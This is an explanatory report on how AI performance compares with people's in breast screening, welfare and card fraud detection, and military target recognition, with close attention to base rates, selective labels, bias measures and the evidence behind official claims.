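In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI answered 68.9% of 1,886 questions correctly, and people correctly answered another 8.9% that the AI got wrong. Someone who always knew when to override the AI would bring the pair's accuracy to 77.8%. If people overrode it in half of the cases where they should, but also changed one in ten of its correct answers to wrong ones, the pair would score 66.5%, which is worse than the AI alone. As the AI improves, it leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct. An AI with 95% accuracy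 is wrong on only 5% of questions, so a person who changes more than about 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones will lower its accuracy even if they catch every mistake.

In the experiment, the AI's confidence determined which questions went to people. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

These results compare partners only on the cases in the experiment, so they don't by themselves justify removing people wherever the AI is stronger. The AI may lose its lead on changed data or against an opponent, and a person's ability to override it then matters more. A person and an AI can also be paired without the person receiving advice on every case. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found somewhat more cancers than AI alone.

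People may also get better at working with an AI if they learn when it is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in Vaccaro's review and finds that most gave participants no feedback on their results. There is tentative evidence that humans and AI performed better together in the studies that did. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also received feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. In breast screening, feedback on missed cancers can take two years.

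### Relying on the AI too much

People can fail to benefit from an AI by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real screening software is wrong much less often, and these ratings affected no patients, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but not how often this happens at work.

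An AI's failure to mark a cancer can also mislead readers. In a study of ten British screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If an AI misses 10% of cancers, a 32-point drop on those would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. To make up for it, the readers' sensitivity for the other 90% would have to rise by about 3.6 points. The higher sensitivity in MASAI suggests that the gains in that trial outweighed any such losses.

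Training may not stop doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received faulty suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately. Using a human adviser instead may not help either, since another experiment found that wrong advice did about as much harm when doctors thought it came from a human expert.

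Relying on AI might also weaken people's skills. At four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months after. These periods were short, and the patients may have differed between them. If the decline is real, a human baseline measured before a hospital adopts AI will overstate how well its staff would later perform without it.

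## Fraud detection in government and banking

A fraud that nobody investigates may never be found, whereas a cancer that screening misses is usually found within a few years. An agency knows whether a claim was fraudulent only if its staff chose to investigate it, and it usually builds and tests its model on those investigated claims. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are the known answers, and they are selective when past decisions determine which cases have one.

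Suppose 400 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. Half the fraudsters have changed address often, which makes caseworkers suspicious. The other half have hidden savings, which do not appear on the form. Staff investigate the 1,000 claims with many addresses, and a model learns from the results.

| | Claims | Fraudulent | Flagged by the model | Flagged and fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated by staff | 1,000 | 200 | 250 | 160 |
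| Never investigated | 9,000 | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 400 | 350 | 170 |

The agency knows which claims are fraudulent only in the first row, where the model has a sensitivity of 80% and 64% of its flags are correct. Across all claims, its sensitivity is 42.5% and 49% of its flags are correct. The first row therefore overstates both measures, but it understates specificity, which is 89% there and 98% overall.

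The caseworkers look even better than the model because they picked every fraud in the data. They appear to have missed no fraud, although they missed half of it. A test on these claims can't show whether the model finds fraud that staff overlook, which may be the main reason for buying it. If the agency investigates only the claims the model flags and then retrains it on the results, the model will have little chance to learn about hidden savings.

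A random sample solves this because claims are chosen whether or not anyone suspects them. The agency could investigate the 100 claims that only the model flagged, plus a random tenth of the 8,900 that neither staff nor the model picked. It would expect to find 19 frauds in that tenth, which implies about 190 in the whole group and gives the right sensitivity of 42.5%. With so few frauds in the sample, the estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 53%. The agency would also have to investigate about 870 honest people, and the sample can't correct investigators' mistakes.

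### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. Caseworkers did this screening at the time, and more than half of the investigations that followed found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, so a mistaken flag burdens applicants even if they eventually get the money. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. Its internal documents also listed avoiding bias against vulnerable groups and outperforming human caseworkers as aims, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

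The model used 15 data points, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", although in practice they flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

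Before deploying the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers for bias too, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

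To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating and more to those whom staff had cleared. They did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups.

Whether a model counts as fair also depends on the measure. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be investigated needlessly. But 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports points out that if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing one disparity tends to increase another.

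In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in a public Dutch register of government algorithms, states that the model can judge better than a staff member which applications need investigation. The entry still contained that sentence in September 2025, two years after the city had stopped using the model.

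The city says the live pilot ran from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was supposed to flag fewer, and it was no better at identifying the applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

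The comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it sounds. Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed each application the model scored, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two methods. Both accounts could be true. According to the register entry, enforcement staff checked the flagged applications, while benefits staff handled the rest and could still refer them for investigation. People therefore saw every application, but apparently after the model had sorted them. If so, the city had to compare the model with caseworkers' earlier results on other applications.

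The model probably flagged too many applications because its threshold didn't account for how few needed investigation. It flagged any application with a score above 0.56, which would be sensible if half of all applications needed investigation, as in the training data. If the true share was nearer 7%, correcting for the changed base rate turns a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9% that the application needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

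The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it. Suppose the pilot screened equal numbers of men and women and wrongly flagged 200 people. A split of 110 women and 90 men would make women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

The project's manager wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but conceded that the city couldn't rule out that it was discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for outside advice.

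Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. One of the model's developers called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", and an outside consultant asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. They have a point if the only question is which screening makes fewer or fairer errors, because the pilot didn't show that caseworkers were better. But a more accurate model wouldn't have answered every objection. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

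### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance, a loan to cover their costs until the first payment. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score these requests for risk of fraud. Staff review the high-risk ones and decide whether to pay.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes the model as around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a randomised control group. Staff review a mix of high-risk and randomly chosen requests without knowing which are which, so the model's rating can't affect their judgement. They judged the high-risk requests fraudulent 2.9 times as often as the randomly chosen ones.

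The contents of the random sample are not entirely clear. DWP says that the sample combines requests rated low-risk and high-risk "in equal proportions". If half of the sample were high-risk requests, its refusal rate would be at least half the high-risk rate, so the ratio could be at most 2, not 2.9. DWP presumably takes the same fraction of each group, or adjusts the result to represent all requests. Either way, DWP is comparing the model with random selection.

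People repeating the figure have tended to leave out that comparison. *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*, in the trade publication Government Transformation, reported that the model was three times more effective than "manual sampling", which sounds like a comparison with human judgement. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) quotes a DWP spokesperson who called it "three times better" without saying what it was better than. DWP has published no comparison with caseworkers choosing which requests to check. Nor has it compared the model with the face-to-face meetings that applicants had to attend before the pandemic, which Currie and Spring (2025) describe in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*.

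The ratio also doesn't measure how often the model is right, and DWP hasn't published the refusal rate for either random or flagged requests. If staff refuse 1% of random requests, they refuse 2.9% of flagged ones, and 97 of every 100 people flagged are legitimate claimants. If they refuse 20% of random requests, they refuse 58% of flagged ones.

The savings from the model are small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee from DWP's most senior civil servant, puts them at less than £5.0 million over three years, from around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff rejected. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives £4.4 million and notes that DWP has no estimate of what the model costs. The rejected requests average about 2,300 a year, equal to less than 0.2% of the 1.4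 million advances DWP paid in 2024–25.

A model can be three times better than chance and still save little, because the ratio doesn't depend on how many requests it flags. The share of fraud the model stops is unknown, because DWP's estimate of fraud and error in advances for 2024–25 runs from nothing to £60 million. The model saves about £1.5 million a year, which would be about 2% of the fraud that reached it if the true figure is at the top of that range, but could be most of it if the figure is near the bottom.

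Schofield attributes the wide range to DWP's lack of a formal random enquiry programme to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* explains that the department estimates losses for benefits in general from a sample of claims. The random control group consists of advance requests that staff put through the ordinary review, and DWP uses it to check the model rather than to measure fraud. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral, so a genuine claimant who couldn't produce the right document might count as a success for the model. Even so, publishing the refusal rate among low-risk requests would give outsiders a rough idea of how much fraud the model misses.

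DWP also says that the model contributed to more than halving advances fraud, but given the dates, it could have contributed little. In a 2020 report, auditors put the loss at £100 million to £150 million over 18 months, or roughly £65 million to £100 million a year. By 2021–22, before the model went into regular use, DWP's estimate had already fallen to between £20 million and £85 million. The later range of £0 to £60 million overlaps with that one, so fraud may not have fallen since the model arrived. Schofield credits DWP's controls as a whole with preventing far more fraud than the model stopped directly.

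In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and how many of those referrals were upheld. The minister answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This is consistent with the other documents if "investigation" means work by fraud investigators, since the model sends requests to caseworkers for review. But it meant the minister gave no referral or outcome rates, which are needed to judge the model.

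In DWP's fairness analysis, the model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. It referred non-British nationals 2.27 times as often as British ones, and the referrals were about equally likely to be correct. Legitimate non-British claimants were therefore more than twice as likely to face a review as legitimate British ones, which would count as unfair by Amsterdam's measure. DWP decided to keep using the model and retrain it. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry in August 2026 (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). It was partly reassured that the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor, though Smart Check didn't use it either.

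Human-written rules may also perform no better than chance. DWP uses rules to select existing Universal Credit claims for a check called Targeted Case Review. In 2024–25, 20% of the claims reviewed were incorrect, while a random sample for DWP's annual statistics found errors in 24%. DWP says the two figures aren't comparable, because the reviews target large errors, while the random sample includes any error over 10p. Comparing the money recovered per review would address this reasonable objection. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is now testing an AI model to choose claims for review. A fair test would have the same staff review claims chosen by the model, by the existing rules and at random.

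### Michigan's MiDAS

Unlike DWP and Amsterdam, Michigan did not keep people in charge of the final decision. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that could issue fraud findings and order people to repay benefits with heavy penalties, without any member of staff looking at the case.

Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results of the state's later review of fraud findings from the system's first two years.

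| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together that is about 44,000 wrong findings, close to the 40,000 false accusations that the Pulitzer Center mentions. The 93% error rate often given in news reports comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered about 22,000 of the automated findings.

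These rates cover only cases in which the agency had found fraud. About 15% of the findings MiDAS made on its own were correct, but the rates don't measure its accuracy across all claimants, most of whom it never accused, or how much fraud it missed. When people were involved, almost half of the findings were wrong. This lower error rate suggests that staff caught some mistakes, but the two groups contained different cases, so the difference may have other causes.

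Some of the errors came from a crude rule. Employers reported earnings by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in four weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $400 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those in which they claimed benefits. The system sent questions to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and it could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. A caseworker who telephoned the employer would have cleared up many of these cases. MiDAS used fixed rules and didn't learn from data, so its record is weak evidence of how accurate modern AI would be, but it does show the danger of acting on a system's flags without verifying them.

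### Payment cards

Card fraud is much rarer than the errors that benefit agencies look for. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) released a widely used dataset of European card payments alongside *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*. The dataset covers two days in September 2013 and contains 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, a base rate of 0.17%. At that rate, if a system caught 80% of frauds and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of genuine payments, about one in five flagged payments would be fraudulent.

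Banks have an advantage over benefit agencies because card fraud has a victim. Cardholders who notice a strange charge usually report it, so a bank eventually learns about many of the frauds its system missed. But it may never learn whether a payment it declined was genuine, because the customer may simply use another card. Selective labels therefore tend to hide false alarms in banking and missed fraud in benefits.

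Customers' reports of fraud also take time to arrive. Suppose a bank's customers suffer 1,000 attempted frauds in June. The system flags 600, which investigators confirm within days, and misses 400. By the end of the month, customers have reported only 100 of those 400. The bank would calculate a sensitivity of 600 out of 700, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%. It could wait two or three months for the remaining reports, but by then the fraudsters may have changed their methods, and the accurate figure would only measure how well the system detected the old ones.

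In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) studied more than 75 million payments made over three years. Investigators can check only a small number of alerts each day, so recent labels marking payments as fraudulent or genuine are few and come from payments the system had already flagged. Older labels are plentiful but may be out of date. Training one model on the investigators' recent labels and another on the delayed ones, then combining their scores, worked better than pooling all the data. The study also shows why a bank should test a system on payments made after those it was trained on. Mixing the months would let the system learn from fraud tactics that nobody would have seen yet in real use.

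UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reported in its *Annual Fraud Report 2025* that banks prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024 while £722 million got through, so they stopped about two-thirds of it by value. These figures don't compare AI with people. They cover online banking and cheques as well as cards, and they reflect passwords, security codes and human investigators as well as AI. They also leave out genuine payments that banks blocked by mistake.

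Stripe, a payments company that sells fraud detection, said in 2025 that a new AI model had raised its detection of card testing at large businesses from 59% to 97%. In card testing, thieves make many small payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work. The figures are Stripe's own, and the comparison is with its earlier software. Some of the gain could have come from flagging more payments, which can't be ruled out without the false alarm rates before and after.

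Comparing AI with people would make little sense for the first decision, whether to approve a payment, because a shop needs an answer within seconds and no bank could have staff judge every payment. A comparison could work at the next stage, where investigators decide which flagged payments were fraudulent. A bank could give investigators and the AI the same alerts, then check their answers against customers' later reports. It would have to let a random share of the flagged payments through, and cover any losses, to find out how many were genuine.

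## Military target recognition

Outsiders have limited evidence of how well armies recognise targets, because armed forces keep their full tests secret. The public evidence consists of officials' remarks, test figures that reached journalists, reports on particular incidents and records of strikes. Most of it concerns one American programme, Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the name Maven refers to two things, which news reports often treat as one. The first is a set of computer-vision models that find and label objects, such as vehicles, in drone and satellite images. The second is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that shows those labels on a map alongside radar, intelligence documents and other data, and lets staff plan and order strikes. A strike planned on the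 platform can go wrong even if the vision models make no mistakes.

### Maven's accuracy

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, says on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven has helped improve the accuracy of the agency's models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The page gives no test data, so readers can't tell which people the models were compared with, on what images or by what measure. The wording could mean that the models have reached human level or only that the agency is working towards it. The claim also combines three tasks, and a model might detect more objects than analysts do but be worse at classifying them.

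Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Its training images came largely from deserts, so one would expect covariate shift to lower its accuracy elsewhere.

These figures are also hard to interpret. The 60% could be a sensitivity (the share of tanks that Maven found) or a positive predictive value (the share of its "tanks" that were tanks), and neither gives the number of false alarms per image. Such percentages mean little without a description of the test. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first algorithm reached about 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings a week after its combat trials began. The software is unlikely to have got worse over the next six years,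 so the tests probably used different images and objects.

The 2024 comparison is out of date, since image recognition has improved a great deal and Maven has changed with it. But the newer figures that officials have made public measure how much Maven is used and how much imagery analysts sort, not how accurate the results are. In May 2025 NGA's director said that Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts had sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, which they could have done while making either more or fewer errors. Maven's models may well beat analysts at some tasks now, but nobody outside the government can check.

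### A missile seen from above

In 2021, Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described a failed test of an experimental target recognition program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data but estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

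This is mainly covariate shift, because the missiles looked different from above but their correct label was the same. Correcting for a new base rate therefore wouldn't have helped. The number of missiles changed along with the sensor and the angle, so the account doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The program's overconfidence is more worrying than its low accuracy. Someone who trusted its stated confidence would expect about 10 errors in 100 identifications but get about 75.

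Simpson blamed the training data. Developers of a civilian product could collect more, but armies often can't. Defense One points out that developers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every angle, while few people can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles that way. Artificially generated images can supply some of the missing data, provided that their makers know how the real object would look to the sensor.

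Simpson didn't mention how many images the test used or how people did on them. Trained analysts would probably have recognised most of the missiles from above, but that is a guess. The program was also experimental, and five years have passed. The account is good evidence that a recogniser can fail this way, but we can infer little from it about how often current ones do.

### Strikes in Syria and Somalia

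Evidence from actual operations has only recently started to appear. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the British monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected the survivor's account of civilian harm.

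If the survivor was right, Maven outperformed people at detection and the result was still a disaster. There was a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was inside it. Identifying the occupants is a different classification task, which a score for finding vehicles doesn't measure.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where American forces had been fighting the militant group al-Shabaab for years. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven arrived there in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' database of strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts.

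| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The third row follows from the first two, and most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The last row is also weak evidence of a change, because if its fractions stand for 9 strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

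A bigger problem is that the comparison has no control group. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes. The Obama administration had already loosened them in 2016 to let American forces protect African troops, as The War Horse describes, so the rules also changed within the earlier period. Looser rules could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike even if Maven had no effect. To separate the two causes, researchers would need either a similar region that got the new rules but not Maven, or a list of the strikes in which Maven played a part, which the Pentagon keeps secret.

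The American magazine The Intercept published a version of the analysis titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The title is accurate, but readers will probably take it to mean that AI caused the rise. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from the available cases. He also finds no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduces harm. The data count against a large reduction in harm per strike, unless the new rules hid it.

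### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) has recorded at least 157 deaths, 123 of them children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though its military has said that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby base. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late November. Nearly everything known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials.

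Headlines have disagreed about whether humans or AI were to blame for a deadly strike on an Iranian school. Albergotti (2026) was published in March as *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and Erfan (2026) in September as *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The facts the two articles report are easier to reconcile than their titles.

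The best-supported cause of the school strike is an out-of-date record. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, citing Amnesty International). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, which continued to list the building as military (The Decoder, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times).

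Weak checks then failed to catch the mistake. According to Just Security, officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, drew up the coordinates without comparing the old data with current images. American doctrine includes an optional further check on the intelligence behind a target, but it's unclear whether anyone ordered it. Centcom's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one (Zhang 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*).

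Erfan summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike on an Iranian primary school, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, says some Centcom staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent information about targets. The software apparently didn't do this, and Palantir said it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting defects in the intelligence.

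None of these accounts describes a vision model labelling a current image of the school as a military building. Albergotti's sources said that software for comparing old and new images would normally be used only after a human reviewer noticed something odd, and they didn't know whether anyone had asked for it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. If so, Maven may simply have passed on the database's mistake, which a perfect score on a benchmark of current images wouldn't have prevented.

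Albergotti argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible, and the military seems to agree. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system since the strike. The system can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, but it still can't correct the official databases.

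The new check is also a classifier, and its accuracy isn't public. Suppose 100 of 10,000 listed targets have become civilian buildings, and the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the correctly listed targets. Reviewers would have to examine 585 flagged targets, of which 495 were correctly listed. Another 10 civilian buildings would stay on the list unflagged. Staff who assumed the software had caught everything would repeat the mistake made at Minab.

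### Speed, scale and tired analysts

The case for these systems rests mostly on speed and volume. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. CSIS also quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff.

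Much of that saving may have little to do with classification. Maven's founding director told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data from separate systems and 3% analysing it. Putting everything on one screen would save most of the collection time even if the vision models were mediocre. CSIS may be right that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but all its figures are about speed.

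A stronger argument is that people can't look at everything. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

A less accurate classifier can find more targets than analysts who don't have time to watch all the footage, which can reverse the comparison from 2024. Suppose that Maven's 60% and the analysts' 84% are sensitivities, and that analysts have time to watch half of the footage. If targets are spread evenly, the analysts find 42% of them, while Maven scans all of the footage and finds 60%. Analysts would have to watch more than 71% of the footage to find more targets than Maven. In conditions where Maven finds only 30%, they would need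 to watch just 36%. The calculation leaves out false alarms, and analysts who know where to look will do better than it suggests.

The analysts who do watch may also perform below 84%. Trajectory Magazine describes labelling images as tedious and says it leads to burnout and errors from fatigue. Real footage is mostly empty, and people miss a larger share of objects when those objects are rare, as the experiments with luggage X-rays showed. A fair test would therefore use analysts who are well into a normal shift, with targets as rare as they are on patrol.

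People have also made deadly identification errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators attributed this to human error under pressure. In Kabul in 2021, American forces mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State militant and killed ten civilians. Anyone who judges AI by Minab alone holds it to a standard that people don't meet.

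But when faster targeting leads to more strikes, it also leads to more wrongful ones unless the error rate falls enough to offset the increase. An army that went from 64 strikes to 153, as in Somalia, would have to cut its error rate by 58% to keep the number of mistakes the same. Faster targeting also leaves less time for review. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

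Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged. He thinks AI that only copies current practice could speed up that kind of error. He considers checking the results afterwards more important than whether a person or a machine decides, because without those checks a military can't know if its tools are making things better or worse.

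### What strike records leave out

Comparing strikes that people planned alone with strikes that involved AI can rarely settle whether AI recognizes targets better than people do, because strike records cover only the people and buildings that someone decided to attack. Investigated benefit claims have a similar limitation, since they can't show how much fraud an agency missed.

In an invented case, analysts assess 1,000 vehicles and recommend striking 50. Investigators later establish that 45 carried fighters and 5 carried civilians, so 10% of the strikes were wrong. The other 950 vehicles drive away. The table shows two of the many possibilities that fit this record.

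| | Few fighters missed | Many fighters missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters struck | 45 | 45 |
| Civilians struck | 5 | 5 |
| Fighters left alone | 5 | 100 |
| Civilians left alone | 945 | 850 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 31% |

The analysts' sensitivity is unknown and could be excellent or poor. Their specificity can't be calculated either, because that requires the number of civilians they correctly left alone, and nobody reports those cases. If 10% of an AI system's strikes were also wrongful, the system might still be much better or much worse than these analysts.

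Real records usually don't include even a figure like that 10%. Reports of civilian harm combine cases where attackers mistake civilians for fighters with cases where they correctly identify a fighter but also kill people nearby. Only the first kind is a classification error, so the "more than 1 in 5" from Somalia isn't an error rate for either people or software.

The reference standard is also in dispute. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from US actions there since 2007 at between 91 and 167, while US forces have confirmed 5. Airwars relies on local news, social media, official statements and documents journalists obtained. It can overcount when local reports are wrong, and it can miss deaths in places reporters can't reach. The military has better access to its own footage, but it has a stake in the result and may not know who died. The Intercept investigated one US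 strike in Somalia in which the Americans misread what they were seeing and never learned how many people they had killed.

Finally, outsiders seldom know whether AI was involved. After a strike on 2 February 2024 killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Centcom told Airwars that there was no indication anyone had used AI in the targeting. Yet according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an American official had said that the military was using computer vision to find possible threats in operations during that period. Both statements can be true, because the software needn't have contributed to every strike. But researchers can't tell from such remarks which strikes involved AI.

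### What deception adds

Soldiers try to avoid detection, whereas hospital patients don't try to fool the scanner. Crews can use decoys, netting or printed patterns that sometimes defeat aerial detectors. Simpson saw the missile test as a reminder that AI is vulnerable to false data.

*Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025), written by four Air Force officers who include experienced test pilots, argues that this problem and two others make autonomous combat aircraft unrealistic in the near term: AI perceives complicated scenes poorly, and an enemy's wartime behaviour can't be in the training data before the war starts. The officers stress that instruments in combat may already show friendly aircraft as hostile, or aircraft where there are none. Experienced pilots can recognise that they don't understand a situation and look for more information, which the missile program in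 Simpson's account did not do.

In a well-known contest, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. Unlike the pilot, the software received its opponent's exact position, speed and direction at every moment. The contest tested flying and did not test recognition, so it can't support a claim that AI would identify aircraft better than pilots do.

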